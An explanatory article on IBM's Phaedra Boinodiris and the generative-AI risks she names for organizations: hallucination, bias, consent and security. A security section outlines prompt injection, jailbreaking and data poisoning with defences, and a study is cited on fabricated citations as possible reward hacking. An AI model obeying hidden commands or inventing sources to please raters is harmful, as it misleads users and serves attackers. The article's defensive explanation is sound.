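# Phaedra Boinodiris on the risks of generative AI for organizations

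## Who Boinodiris is and the four risks she names

Phaedra Boinodiris leads the responsible AI practice at IBM Consulting, the part of IBM that advises other organizations on technology. Since 2023 she has warned in articles, talks and interviews about four risks to companies and public bodies that adopt generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content. The risks are false answers, bias, training data of unknown origin, and attacks, and she warns that a loss of trust follows from them. Her remedies rely more on people and procedures than on software. In an interview on Smart Talks with IBM, a podcast the company makes with Pushkin Industries and iHeartRadio, she called trust in AI a sociotechnical problem, one that depends on people and institutions as well as technology, and said that a tool alone could not solve it.

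### Her work, and who wrote it

IBM's current biography, *Phaedra Boinodiris*, gives her title as Global Leader for Trustworthy AI. In the Smart Talks interview, she describes some of her work with clients. One client had an AI model that inferred its employees' technical skills and wanted it to infer their soft skills too, such as what kind of communicators they were. Others asked for help setting up an AI ethics board or wanted her team to train staff to spot unexpected patterns in a model.

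She wrote the book *AI for the Rest of Us* with Beth Rudden, a former IBM distinguished engineer who now runs the software company Bast AI. IBM's current biography of Boinodiris calls her the book's author, while an older version correctly says "co-author". In March 2025, she and Rudden revisited the book's claims in an article of the same name. They had argued that useful AI does not need massive datasets and supercomputers, that ontologies (structured maps of the knowledge in a field) make AI less opaque, and that companies should reveal what data went into their models. They count the Chinese developer DeepSeek as confirmation that smaller, more focused models can win, but the example is weak because the models that made DeepSeek's name were very large, even though it cut the cost of training. They also discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act toward a goal, and warn that governance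 matters more as fewer humans take part.

More recently, Boinodiris has taken a public role on North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. *AI Leadership Council Members*, from the state's Department of Information Technology (NCDIT), lists her alongside legislators, technology executives, academics and a union officer. According to NCDIT's release *Governor Stein Announces Executive Order on AI* (2025), Governor Josh Stein created the council by executive order on September 2, 2025, and it only advises him and state agencies on AI strategy, policy and training. The same order requires an AI oversight team in every state agency and sets terms for a public training program in AI literacy and fraud prevention.

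These sources differ in how directly they reflect her own views. She wrote the book and the March 2025 article with Rudden. In her interviews on Smart Talks and Pondering AI, a podcast on which she discussed AI literacy and accountability, she answers in her own words, but the hosts chose the questions. IBM publishes articles under her name, and she was the sole presenter of an IBM-hosted webinar on the risks of language models, which EnvZone's *Unique risks of Large Language Models* advertised. IBM's *Foundation models* (February 2024) is a report from the company's AI Ethics Board. She was one of 25 members of the group that produced it, and the report doesn't identify which lines are hers.

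IBM also earns money when clients follow the advice to audit and govern AI, though the advice may still be good. It sells watsonx.governance, software for overseeing AI models, and in June 2026 it was advertising a top-tier ranking for its governance platform, which Ashoori and Byrd announced in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (2026). An IBM article on diversity in AI ends with links to that software and to IBM Consulting's help with the EU AI Act. The same text appears on GovTech as *The Importance of Diversity in AI Isn't Opinion, it's Math*, at an address marked "sponsored".

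### How a language model produces text

Most of her warnings about generative AI concern large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. These models are neural networks, in effect very long calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random.

In training, the developers run text through the network and have it predict each next token. Case Western Reserve University's *LLMs and GenAI in Digital Scholarship* lists Wikipedia and millions of books, articles and web pages as typical material. If the text so far is "The ship struck an", the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability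 the network gave the correct token. If that token is "iceberg" and its probability was 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if its probability was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Over an enormous number of these adjustments, the parameters come to hold patterns of grammar and usage. They also come to hold many facts, because information about what happens to ships makes text about them easier to predict.

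The same mechanism produces answers. Given the user's prompt, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one, usually with an element of chance, so the same question can bring different answers. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its replies. The basic loop doesn't look anything up, but many products now let the model search the web or a company's own documents before it answers.

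Few organizations build generative AI from scratch. Most adapt a foundation model, a large model that its developer trained on broad data, to their own uses. This saves a great deal of money, but they then depend on training data they did not choose and often cannot inspect.

### The four risks in IBM's video

The shortest statement of the risks is an eight-minute video from the YouTube channel IBM Technology, titled "Risks of Large Language Models (LLM)" according to ChatTube's *Unveiling the Dangers of Large Language Models*, a third-party summary. A full transcript circulates under the title *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations and Bias*. Neither the summary nor the transcript identifies the presenter or gives a date, though the speaker opens with the excitement around ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Boinodiris's webinar covered much the same subject, but that doesn't establish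 that she is the speaker, so it is safer to attribute the video to IBM.

In the Smart Talks interview, Boinodiris listed what people should ask before they trust an AI model: how accurate it is, how fair it is, whether anyone can explain its decisions, what data about them went into it, and whether it can withstand people who try to trick it. She was talking about AI in general, including systems that make decisions about someone's livelihood. In the video, she applies almost the same list to language models and gives a remedy for each item.

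The first risk is hallucination, a fluent but false or invented answer. Boinodiris dislikes the word because it makes a statistical error sound like a human experience. As a remedy, she proposes explainability, the ability to show people why a system gave a particular output. An organization could connect the model to a knowledge graph, which stores facts, the links between them, and the source of each fact.

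To address bias, Boinodiris recommends a culture of diverse, multidisciplinary teams and structured audits of the model's behavior before and after it goes into use. Consent concerns whether the people behind the training data agreed to its use and whether copyright restricts that use. For this risk she recommends auditing and accountability, including governance processes, legal compliance, a way for people to give feedback, and a readable fact sheet on where the data came from. Security covers several kinds of attack, such as commands hidden in web pages and false data planted in training sets, and she recommends education to address them.

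The risks and remedies do not match one to one. Auditing appears under both bias and consent. Boinodiris presents education as the remedy that ties all the others together, which makes more sense than treating it as an answer to security alone. Staff who understand hidden commands can avoid giving a model too much power, but their understanding does not stop such a command from reaching it.

Boinodiris's explanation of how models work also needs correcting. She says a model predicts the next "syntactically correct" word and not an accurate answer. *What are AI hallucinations?* (China, 2023), an IBM explainer updated in July 2026, says more accurately that developers train these models to produce output that looks statistically credible. The −log p penalty falls when a model learns anything that makes text easier to predict, which often includes true facts as well as grammar. Next-word prediction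 therefore explains why a well-written answer can be false, but not how often that happens.

The video is also little help in deciding which risks to address first. Boinodiris asks what misinformation would cost a brand, a business or society, but she doesn't estimate the likelihood or cost of any of the four risks. She starts with accuracy and ends with security, whereas in an IBM survey on what held back investment in generative AI, more organizations named cybersecurity (57%) than privacy (51%) or accuracy (47%). The ethics board quotes these figures in its 2024 report.

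### The ethics board's longer list

The board sorted its risks by how new they are. "Traditional" risks are known from earlier forms of AI. "Amplified" risks are also known, but foundation models make them worse. "New" risks arise from the models' ability to generate content. The board also grouped the risks by whether they concern what goes into a model, what comes out of it, or wider challenges such as legal compliance and effects on society. The tables have 49 entries, of which eight are traditional, 18 amplified and 23 new.

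The new ones cluster at the output end. Of the 17 output risks, 12 are new. Of the 14 that arise in training and tuning, only one is: feeding a model's output back in as training data without proper human checks. Trouble over data is mostly an old problem that has grown. Set against this list, the video's four risks look like this:

| Risk in the video | Remedy in the video | Closest entries on the board's list |
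|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Explainability | Hallucination (new); unreliable attribution of sources (new); unexplainable output (amplified) |
| Bias | Culture and audits | Decision bias (traditional); data bias (amplified); output bias (new) |
| Consent | Auditing and accountability | Informed consent (traditional); data provenance and data usage rights (both amplified); copyright infringement (new) |
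| Security | Education | Data poisoning (traditional); evasion attacks, which alter a model's input to make it err (amplified); prompt-based attacks (new) |

The video's speaker introduces all four as "unique risks of generative AI", which is too strong given the board's own labels. Bias, consent and security each have a part that predates generative AI, and only hallucination has no traditional entry. This affects where an organization should start. A company that already checks its data licenses and tests its hiring software for unequal results can extend that work to language models. It is less likely to have anything in place for invented answers or for attacks written in ordinary English.

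The labels are judgments, and some are hard to defend. The board labels the use of a model to spread disinformation as new, but the effect of misinformation on people's ability to think and choose for themselves as amplified. It also labels using a model solely to harm people as new, although criminals used software long before chatbots existed.

The field can also be divided by where risks come from, not only by age. Stackpole, in *Where to look for generative AI risks*, an article from MIT's Sloan School of Management, separates "embedded" risks, which are inherent in the technology, from "enacted" ones, which come from how an organization deploys it. This may be the more useful division for a manager. In one of the video's examples, a call center replaces its staff with a language model, which gives a customer a wrong answer that the customer has no way to correct. The wrong answer is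 an embedded risk, while the lack of a way to correct it is an enacted one, because it was the company's decision.

The board also covers issues that the video leaves out. One is what employees type into a model, and the board cites a Samsung employee who accidentally leaked sensitive source code to ChatGPT. Others are ownership of the content a model generates, job losses, and the poorly paid workers who prepare training data.

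Both the video and the board's list include environmental harm. The speaker says that training a new large language model emits as much carbon as over 100 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. The board also includes the water used to cool data centers, and rates the problem as amplified. Nobody can check the flight comparison because the speaker cites no source, names no model, and doesn't specify whether a flight means one passenger's share of the emissions or the whole aircraft's, which differ by a factor of hundreds.

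A year later, a group of IBM researchers that did not include Boinodiris turned the board's list into a working reference. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) regroups the risks by whether they originate in a model's input, in its use (labeled "inference"), in its output, or outside the technology. It also links the entries to other organizations' lists. Hallucination, for instance, is linked to "confabulation" in the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and to "overreliance" in a list from OWASP, a software security group. A company that has classified its risks under one scheme can therefore carry them over to another without starting again.

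The researchers also released open-source tools that partly provide the ranking missing from the video. A user describes a planned use of AI, and a language model selects the risks that matter most for it. Other tools match those risks with detection software and recommended actions. The language model can select the wrong risks, and Bagehorn and colleagues hold that human oversight and manual checks remain essential for compliance and auditing.

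## False answers, data of unknown origin and attacks

### Why models give false answers

IBM's video *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations and Bias* explains false answers with an example. Poet X wrote three poems, but one source in the training data credits them to Z, so a model trained on all the sources may name Z as the author. The speaker adds that the model may name the wrong author even when the sources agree, and calls these mistakes statistical errors.

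The training penalty, −log p, explains the first mistake. Suppose nine passages in ten credit X and one credits Z. If p is the probability the model gives to X, the average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.9. A program that picks names in proportion to their probability will then answer Z about one time in ten. Developers can make the program always pick the most likely name, but that helps here only because the majority is right. If most of the web repeats a false attribution, the model will probably repeat it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this "garbage in, garbage out" and note that later training removes some such errors, including common misconceptions.

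The second mistake needs another explanation. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, proved that standard training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays do not, so a model that never saw a person's birthday can only guess. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the data is a good estimate of how often the model will meet one it never saw. Calling that share s, they showed that the following almost certainly holds:

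error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the data. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is near zero, the model gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong.

So the speaker is right to call these errors statistical. The video attributes them to next-word prediction, which is a weaker explanation because the proof covers any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it works word by word.

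The bound applies to a model after its first round of training. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage that. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing improves the average score only when the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

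Experiments give the theory some support. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and to guess about the real ones, perhaps because a few traces in the training data make a guess worthwhile. Miao and Kearns tested the link to δ by giving selected training examples extra weight, which made the model overconfident about them. This cut hallucinations by up to 40%, according to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

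Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid it entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, using a calculator for sums, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be far less useful than a chatbot.

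### Invented citations

The video's speaker considers a false answer more dangerous when the model attaches sources to it, because the reader thinks there is proof. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a short news article, reports that a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a judge imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

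Asking a model for sources can make this worse. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open-weight models. Some were base models, which had only their initial training, and others had been trained further to follow instructions. A third of the questions had no correct citation, and another third concerned obscure work. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in the further-trained models but not in the three base models, with a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

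One explanation is that people who rate answers during training reward those that look well sourced without checking the sources. Naboulsi calls this possible but unproven, since the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. The models were also much smaller than today's best, and the questions were unusually hard. Still, a company that tells its staff to "always ask for sources" should first make sure its model can look them up.

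### The call center and Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the nearest real case to the video's call center, whose customer had no way to correct a wrong answer. On November 11, 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not apply after traveling.

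Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the refund, and it argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

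The case supports the video's warning about cost to a business, but it complicates the remedy, because a feedback channel is of little use to a customer if nobody who receives the complaint can put things right. Moffatt had a way to report the error, and a human employee agreed that the answer was misleading.

The Air Canada case is poor evidence about hallucination, however. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, points out that it may not have used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation also took place shortly before ChatGPT was released. An outdated line in a scripted chatbot could have caused the same loss.

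### Pairing the model with recorded sources

The video recommends a design in which software turns the customer's question into a knowledge-graph lookup. The graph returns the stored fact and its source, and the language model puts the fact into a sentence. For the disputed poems, the graph could hold both attributions, each with its source, and its maintainer could mark one as reliable.

If the program refused every question the graph could not answer, it would come close to the system Kalai and colleagues describe. But the speaker wants the model to offer variations on the graph's answer, and each rewording could introduce an error. The design also only partly achieves explainability, because it shows where a fact came from but not how the model arrived at its wording.

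Tests on structured data are the closest to this design, and their results are good. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored databases and reported what they found. Most made no claims that went beyond the data. For the exceptions, such claims averaged 0.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Some of the errors occurred when a query returned only part of a patient's medication list and the model filled in other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the condition.

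Models have more trouble with ordinary documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of known facts so that software could mark every answer without a human or AI judge. Some questions were traps about people or details not in the documents. With about 32,000 tokens of text, the best of 35 open-weight models invented answers to 1.19% of the traps, and other strong models to 5–7%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could handle the length invented answers to more than 10%. Models that were good at finding facts were not always good at reporting that a fact was missing. Roig works for an AI vendor, but the marking method leaves little room for judgment.

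Similar documents cause a different error. Sugue (2026) reports in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* that the AI company Seekr gave two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. When given only the correct statement, the models answered 95.0% and 92.5% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell when Seekr added statements from other years, because the models sometimes answered from the wrong one. This matters to any company that keeps old versions of its policies alongside the current ones.

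Professional tools have had similar problems. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found errors in 17–33% of answers from commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search a case database before answering. A hospital tool that worked from patients' electronic records hallucinated 12% of the time, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The much smaller *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in six of 15 answers from ChatGPT, four of 10 from Gemini and two of 15 from NotebookLM, which cites passages in the user's documents.

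HalluHard shows which errors a web search removes. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 difficult questions on law, research, medicine and coding, and tested models on 500 of them with two follow-up questions each. Outside coding, an AI judge checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. Web search halved the overall hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%. On the research questions, the two kinds of failure changed as follows:

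| Model | Source wrong or nonexistent | Claim not supported by source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, most of the sources were real, but many did not support the claims, partly because the models often could not open the PDFs in which researchers publish. On legal questions, search did not help GPT-5.2 Thinking, and its rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. The AI judge also introduces error, since it agreed with human readers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

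Systems that pass work between several AI agents can hide the problem further. In one case in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a search agent made up a claim and attached links to real articles. A second agent copied both into its notes, and the claim reached the reader with citations to articles that did not contain it. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 claims to have insufficient support.

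These percentages cannot be averaged, because some are shares of trap questions, some of claims and others of whole answers. Most also come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Voss gives a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% correctly. The video's remedy therefore reduces false answers, and it should work best with a small, well-kept store of facts, but someone still has to open the cited source to verify an answer.

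### Consent, copyright and the origin of data

A company can build its own knowledge graph, but it seldom knows what went into the language model that phrases the answers. The fact sheet the video's speaker wants would cover consent and copyright. In *The enterprise guide to AI governance* (IBM Institute for Business Value, October 2024), Boinodiris and three IBM colleagues add further questions, such as whether experts in the subject and people with direct experience of it agree that the developers used the correct data. For higher-risk uses, they want each output to come with evidence of where its data came from.

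The guide's main example for recording this information is a set of data provenance standards from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM. The standards' 22 metadata fields describe where a dataset came from, how it was created and whether a buyer may legally use it. One field identifies the issuer of the data, because companies sometimes republish other people's data as their own. A buyer can use this metadata to reject a dataset or demand changes.

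IBM tested the standards in early 2024 in its process for clearing datasets for training. Staff filled in the fields for several kinds of data, and IBM's ethics experts checked the entries. According to the guide, clearance time fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own.

It is unknown how much of that improvement came from the standards. The guide calls them "a meaningful contributing factor", and Montgomery (2024), in *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency*, explains that IBM made other changes to its technology and processes during the same eight months. IBM had no comparison group without the standards. Faster checks are also not necessarily better checks. The guide says that data quality rose, but the earlier case study, IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), says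 only that initial observations pointed to a possible improvement.

The standards are also "less applicable" to language models trained on public, web-scale data, according to the Data & Trust Alliance's *Data and Trust Aliance Release*. That includes much of the training data that worries the video's speaker. The standards are more useful for datasets that a company buys, or for documents it adds to a model later. They may spread more widely now that OASIS Open, a formal standards body, has taken them up. Its *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance’s Data Provenance Standards* (2025) announced a committee to develop them, with Cisco, Intel and Microsoft among its backers.

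In February 2024 IBM's AI Ethics Board called the law on training data unsettled. US courts have since answered part of the question. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about $3,000 per book. Days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he wrote that authors with better evidence of harm to their market could win. Both were trial-court decisions, which do not bind other judges, so a company that relies on them should check for later rulings. The board also counts the use of data without informed consent as an ethical risk, even where the law allows it.

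European law now requires something like the fact sheet. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce this. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The summary describes the main sources, including the web domains from which the developer took the most material, but it does not list every work or show that anyone consented.

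Voluntary disclosure has been poor. In December 2025, developers averaged about 40 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is scored by academic researchers. The average was 58 in 2024, though the researchers had since changed some of the criteria. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so disclosure on the scale Boinodiris wants is possible for a commercial developer.

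### Leaks, hidden commands and planted data

A language model may leak personal information from its training text. What users type can also leak if the provider stores it and trains a later model on it. Removing one person's data afterward is difficult, and IBM's board warns that a valid removal request could force a company to retrain the model at great expense. Developers can limit the influence of any single record during training, a method called differential privacy, but *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports that this increases hallucinations.

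Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the user's request and any web page or document it consults as one stream of tokens, so it may follow a command that an outsider has hidden in the page or document. The harm depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries may produce a misleading one, but a model that can send email may pass the attacker's instructions to other people, as the video's speaker fears. Companies can limit the damage by restricting what the model can access and having a person approve important actions.

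The speaker also describes jailbreaking, in which users write prompts to get around a model's safety rules, as changing its "original programming". This is misleading because the user changes only the conversation, not the model's parameters. Data poisoning does change the parameters, because the model is trained on false or harmful material that an attacker has planted where developers are likely to collect it. The speaker says that enough planted examples could influence a model "forever", which is too strong, since a developer who discovers the problem can retrain or replace the model. The problem is hard to discover when nobody has recorded where the data came from, so keeping such records helps with security as well as consent.

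Letting a model search the web or read company documents can reduce false answers, but it also exposes the model to text that an attacker may have written. Cybersecurity leaders are best able to weigh the gain in accuracy against this risk, but Boinodiris has complained that many companies leave them out of discussions about AI, according to the synopsis of her undated video interview with Techstrong AI. The synopsis gives no figure.

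Such a company could miss attacks that exploit the mistakes of AI coding tools. Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name, and these tools sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish harmful code under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. In May 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reported on five models that produced about 40,000 answers each. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names they mentioned were invented, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. The five models were not the strongest available by the end of 2026, but companies often choose smaller, cheaper ones for routine work. A manager who looks only at programmers' productivity may see each invented name as a small nuisance, whereas a security team would want to check new packages before anyone installs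 them.

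## Bias and the case for diverse teams

Besides security specialists, Boinodiris wants companies to include people from other professions and with different life experience in decisions about AI, mainly because she thinks a narrow team will overlook bias. She is particularly concerned about disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group of people than for another, whether or not anyone intended them.

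### How bias gets into a model

On Pondering AI, Boinodiris defined data as "an artifact of the human experience". People produce data or build the machines that produce it, so she expects their biases to end up in it. She compares a model to a mirror that reflects those biases back. She said humans have over 180 biases, a figure that SiliconANGLE (2019) attributed to IBM research. The number has little practical use because lists that long include mental habits, such as hindsight bias, that have little to do with how a company treats different groups.

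A model learns such patterns the same way it learns the false attribution of Poet X's poems, by matching the proportions in its training text. If nine in ten sentences about a nurse use "she", a program that always picks the most likely word will write "she" every time. In that case the output exaggerates the pattern in the data, so the comparison with a mirror understates the bias.

Boinodiris discusses the choice of data in an IBM article, *The importance of diversity in AI isn't opinion, it's math*, which a shortened version on GovTech credits to her. She writes that training text greatly overrepresents English and that a "tiny homogeneous group of people" decides what goes into it. She cites no source for the claim about the group. For the claim about language, she quotes a report by Bommasani and colleagues, who found that most of the world's more than 6,000 languages have too little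 text to train a large foundation model.

She also quotes their warning that AI systems may all inherit the biases of a few foundation models. The models they name, such as BERT and T5, are now old, but companies still build many products on models from a handful of developers. If several employers buy hiring tools that run on the same model, one flaw could lead all of them to reject the same applicant. Bommasani and colleagues also note that an improvement to the shared model benefits every product built on it.

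Hiring is one business use where researchers have measured bias. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The researchers varied the candidates' apparent gender and race at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain a gap between groups. The models scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but they scored Black men lower. If employers hired everyone above a fixed score, such gaps would change a candidate's chances of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

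Newer models have replaced these five, so the gaps may have changed in size. The pattern still weakens the mirror comparison, because a model that only reflected past discrimination would be unlikely to favor women. Developers may have overcorrected when they later tried to train prejudice out of the models, but the experiment does not establish the cause. A company therefore cannot assume it knows which group a model will disadvantage. It also needs to check combinations of traits, since comparing women with men would not have revealed the lower scores for Black men.

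### The diversity prediction theorem

In the IBM article, Boinodiris writes that all predictive models are more accurate when they draw on diverse human intelligence and experience, and that this is not an opinion. In *AI ethics and governance in 2025*, Boinodiris (2024) concludes, "It's not about morality; it's about math," and recommends adding linguists, philosophers, parents and young people to the teams that design models.

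The math is the diversity prediction theorem, which concerns a group of people who each guess a number:

(c − θ)² = (1/n)Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n)Σ(sᵢ − c)²

Here θ is the true value, sᵢ is each person's guess, n is the number of people and c is the average of their guesses. The left side is the crowd's squared error. The right side is the average squared error of the individuals minus the spread of their guesses around c.

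The equation holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the sum of (sᵢ − c) and (c − θ). When we square that sum and average over the group, the cross terms disappear because deviations from an average always add up to zero.

Suppose the true value is 50 and three people guess:

| Guesses | Average guess | Crowd error | Average individual error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 46, 48 | 46 | 16 | 18.67 | 2.67 |
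| 40, 50, 66 | 52 | 4 | 118.67 | 114.67 |
| 20, 50, 110 | 60 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,400 |

The people who guessed 40, 50 and 66 made much larger errors on average than those who guessed 44, 46 and 48. But their errors fell on both sides of 50 and mostly canceled, so the average of their guesses was closer to the truth. That is the effect Boinodiris has in mind. The guesses 20, 50 and 110 had by far the most spread, but they produced the worst average. More spread improves the average only if individual error does not rise as much.

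Boinodiris leaves out this condition when she writes that a crowd's error is small if its diversity is large. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. Diversity, measured as the spread of predictions, cannot be negative, so the crowd's squared error can never exceed its members' average squared error. Accurate members therefore guarantee an accurate crowd, but high diversity does not. Because the crowd's squared error cannot be negative either, diversity can be large only when the members' average squared error is at least as large.

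The IBM article also mentions a study that found crowds are wiser when members do not know each other's predictions and when they err in opposite directions. This finding applies better to a company that averages separate sales forecasts than to a project team, whose members talk to each other before they decide.

### What Hong and Page proved

For mathematical support, Boinodiris also cites *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004). In its model, problem solvers search for the best of many possible solutions. Each one starts at some solution, moves only to solutions at least as good, and eventually gets stuck. The members of a group take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until nobody can find an improvement.

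The theorem requires that no solver can always find the best solution alone, that at least one solver in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best, and that one solver is better on average than all the rest. Hong and Page proved that under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group beats an equally large group of top performers chosen from a bigger random draw.

In Romaniega's example, solutions a, b, c and d are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. One solver can improve a to b and c to d, which makes it the best individual. Another can only improve b to c. If the best solver starts at a, it gets stuck at b, and so would any number of copies of it. If the weaker solver joins, it improves b to c, and the best solver then improves c to d. In a large enough draw of solvers, the top performers are all copies of the best solver, while a large random group almost certainly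 includes every solver it needs.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers looked for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver could jump ahead by three fixed distances of up to 12 places. Over 50 trials, groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53 out of 100, while the ten best solvers averaged 92.56. With 20 solvers per group, the gap shrank to less than one point.

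Boinodiris misleadingly describes the random groups as "low-ability". In the one run that Hong and Page report in detail, the worst individual in the pool scored 84.3 and the best 87.3. In their hiring example, applicants score between 60% and 90% on a test and are "all individually capable". The result gives a company no reason to hire people who cannot do the work.

### Thompson's objection and the replies

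The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. If two solutions have equal value, one solver can move from the first to the second and another can move back, so the group never reaches the best solution. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this problem. But the conditions then guarantee that the whole pool together always succeeds and that copies of the best solver sometimes fail, which is nearly what the theorem concludes.

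Thompson also objected to the proof's use of copies of the same solvers. With a pool of six solvers, the proof might compare 50 random picks with the best 50 of 10,000 picks, all from the same six. A company cannot hire 50 people from six applicants. People also behave differently from copies of a program, since ten people painting a house would divide the work, while ten copies would all paint the same wall.

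She attributed the random groups' success in the simulation to randomness. The groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the replies. Page showed in 2015 that the problem of ties was easy to fix, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points did little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. Other researchers found diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. Grim and colleagues also repeated the simulation 1,000 times with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of runs.

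Grim and colleagues still reject the conclusion that diverse groups beat experts. When the numbers on the circle are random, a method that works well in one case is no more likely to work in the next, so the best solvers are just lucky. Real experts can use what they know on similar problems. When Grim and colleagues gave neighboring places on the circle similar values, so that skill could carry over, groups of experts usually did better than diverse groups.

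Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but identify another weakness in the simulation. In nearly half of their runs, the random group's members together had all 12 possible jumps, so the group could search almost exhaustively. When they added a pattern to the numbers that suitable jumps could follow, small groups of the best performers did better than random groups on simpler problems, while random groups had a slight advantage when groups were larger and problems more complex.

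The theorem is thus a poor guide to choosing a team of eight people, but its reasoning can still be useful. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, concedes that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases but defends what he calls "baton-passing", in which one person makes progress where another is stuck. For example, an engineer may be unable to explain why a model rates some families as high risk, while a social worker recognizes that one of its inputs reflects poverty. This is a better argument for Boinodiris's multidisciplinary teams than the claim that diversity is math, though it depends on choosing people with relevant knowledge.

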